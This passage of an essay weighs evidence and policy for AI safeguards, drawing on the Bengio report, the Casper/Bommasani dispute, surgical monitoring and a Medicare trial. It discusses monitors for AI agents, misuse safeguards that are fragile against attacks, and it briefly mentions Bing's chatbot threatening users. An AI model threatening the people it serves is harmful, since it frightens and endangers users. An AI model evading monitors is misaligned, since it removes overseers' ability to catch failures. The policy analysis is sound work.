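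AI companies already rely on safeguards in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If such a model without safeguards would do ten times as much harm as its predecessor, the safeguards have to stop 90% of that harm to leave the public no worse off. Stopping 95% would halve the old level of harm, and stopping 80% would double it.

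Evidence that the safeguards usually work is therefore not enough. The *Second key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), an Australian government summary of a supplement to the international report, describes safeguards against misuse as better than before but still fragile against sophisticated attacks. Those attacks matter most for weapons. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts later found no clear advantage for novices, so the danger may have been smaller than the companies feared, but they did not have that result when they released the models.

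A company can also come to rely on a monitor without ever deciding to. It might add one to agents that can only read files, see no incidents for six months, and then let the agents delete files because the monitor is there. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring would matter far more if Anthropic came to rely on it in this way.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments have to choose rules under the same uncertainty. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring this much evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from appearing.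 Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on certain ingredients is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence at low cost. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union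 had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom one.

Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 colleagues that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They call its milestones too vague to use and object that five of the 17 had industry ties not disclosed in the article. Bommasani's group, joined by three others, published a fuller proposal in 2025 that lists outside interests. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, which is one of Casper and colleagues' main points.

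The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do first, but they differ in emphasis. Casper and colleagues would require many of the steps that Bommasani and colleagues would encourage, and they are less willing to wait for measurements of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. Neither group has settled how much evidence should justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model.

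The comparison with tobacco also has limits. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. Much of the evidence on the worst AI risks does not yet exist, so someone who asks for more may simply want to know the answer. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about registration, where a mistake means some extra paperwork, than about outside assessments, which can be expensive and can give false reassurance if the assessor has too little access.

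Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy. The dilemma is mildest for rules that generate evidence and are easy to repeal, and the two groups of researchers agree on such rules. More research would not help, however, when a company ignores what is already known. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some kinds of incident may persist even though established technical practices could prevent them.

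### When a measure becomes standard

Surgical nerve monitoring illustrates the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues worry about. A panel recommends monitoring, hospitals buy the equipment, and lawyers start asking why a paralysed patient was not monitored. Surgeons, who already name legal concerns as their main reason to monitor, then stop operating without it, leaving researchers no unmonitored patients for comparison. Fehlings and colleagues already doubt that anyone will ever produce a high-quality comparison, and their strong recommendation makes one a little less likely.

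Lock-in does little damage if the measure is clearly worth its cost, as monitoring may well be in the most dangerous operations. In routine operations, monitoring costs about $150 million per 100,000 patients. If it does not help those patients, hospitals could keep spending that money indefinitely without finding out.

Habit can have the same effect as law, and quickly, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI for its second trial.

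In AI, one of Casper and colleagues' proposals could produce lock-in. They would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, to encourage companies to compete on safety. Companies might instead copy each other, because that is the easiest position to defend in court. Every company would then have the same safeguard with the same weakness, and none would be left without it for comparison. Developers would lose less than surgeons, because they could still test copies of a model without the safeguard, but they could no longer compare real users and organisations with and without it.

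### Adoption with conditions

One way to avoid lock-in is to allow or pay for a measure only while its users collect data that could show it does not work. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, did this with an operation for severe emphysema, in which surgeons cut away the most damaged parts of the lungs. The operation was spreading quickly in the mid-1990s because of results from studies without control groups. Medicare stopped paying for it, then agreed to pay only for patients who joined a randomised trial.

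The National Emphysema Treatment Trial assigned 1,218 patients to surgery or to medical treatment alone and reported its main results in 2003. The overall death rate was the same in both groups, but surgery roughly halved it among patients who had damage mainly in the upper lungs and could exercise very little. The organisers had already stopped enrolling another type of patient, because 16% of those who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those treated medically. Medicare then covered the operation for selected patients. Without the trial, surgeons would probably have kept operating on patients for whom surgery increased the risk of death, and might never have identified those who benefited most.

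Doctors learned less from Medicare's condition for implanted defibrillators, which restart a failing heart. From 2005, hospitals had to enter many of the patients who received one in a national registry. The registry included no comparable patients without a device, so researchers could use it to study how hospitals used defibrillators but not to measure how many lives the devices saved. Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018. The emphysema trial succeeded because Medicare's condition for that surgery created a comparison group and took effect before the operation became standard. Critics could fairly object that patients who could not afford to pay for the surgery themselves had to accept random assignment to have any chance of getting it.

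An insurer could do something similar for nerve monitoring in routine fusions, where surgeons disagree. It would pay for monitoring in these operations only at hospitals that randomise the patients, and would keep paying for monitoring in every high-risk patient without conditions.

A regulator that required a monitor for AI agents could stagger its adoption in random order and have the rule lapse on a set date unless the results support it. Outsiders would need access to check those results. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but according to the Australian summary, their commitments are difficult to verify from outside.

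### Harm that is permanent or strikes everywhere at once

The rule treats a loss as a single number, which works well enough when people can learn from early failures. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model is dangerous. A three-month test would catch the danger 70% of the time, and the delay would cost $50 million. If the company could withdraw the model after the first incident, at a loss of $500 million, the test would avert an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 million, or $7 million, and would not be worth the delay. If the harm were permanent and cost $50 billion, the company could not count on correcting its mistake afterwards. With the same 2% chance of danger, the test would then avert an expected loss of $700 million and would be worth the delay.

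Paralysis is permanent too, but it happens to one patient at a time, so surgeons who injure one patient can change how they treat the next. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so they can fail together. If 10,000 operations each carry an independent 0.1% risk of injury, the expected number of injuries is 10, and more than 20 would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 such series. If 10,000 organisations use the same model, and it has a 0.1% chance of failing in all of them on the same day, the expected number of failures is also 10. The most likely outcome is no failures, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 organisations are affected and none can help the others.

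A clean record is also much weaker evidence when failures tend to happen at the same time. After 10,000 operations without an injury, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than about 0.03%. But if 10,000 organisations would all fail together, a day without failures counts as only one trial. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before the one that destroyed it.

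For harms that are both permanent and widespread, the developer should therefore have to show that a release is acceptably safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. The developer also has the information, and other people would bear much of the harm. As Bengio and colleagues note, legal liability for AI harms remains unclear, so a company may leave most of the loss out of its calculation. But delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a model helps find a treatment. That harm belongs in *C*, and a developer who claims it should also have to provide evidence for it.

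The rule can still be useful if, as some critics argue, nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say there are no past data with which to calibrate such predictions. Even so, people can use the rule to calculate how much a safeguard must lower the chance of a disaster to justify its cost. A $10 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss breaks even if it lowers the chance of that loss by 1 in 10,000. People can debate whether such a reduction is plausible without agreeing on the chance itself.

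This reasoning becomes unreliable as the imagined loss grows. Against a loss of $100 trillion, the same safeguard would need to lower the chance by only 1 in 10 million to justify its cost, and no one can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction at all. Before a government imposes an expensive measure on these grounds, its supporters should at least be able to produce the failure in a test and show that the measure stops it.
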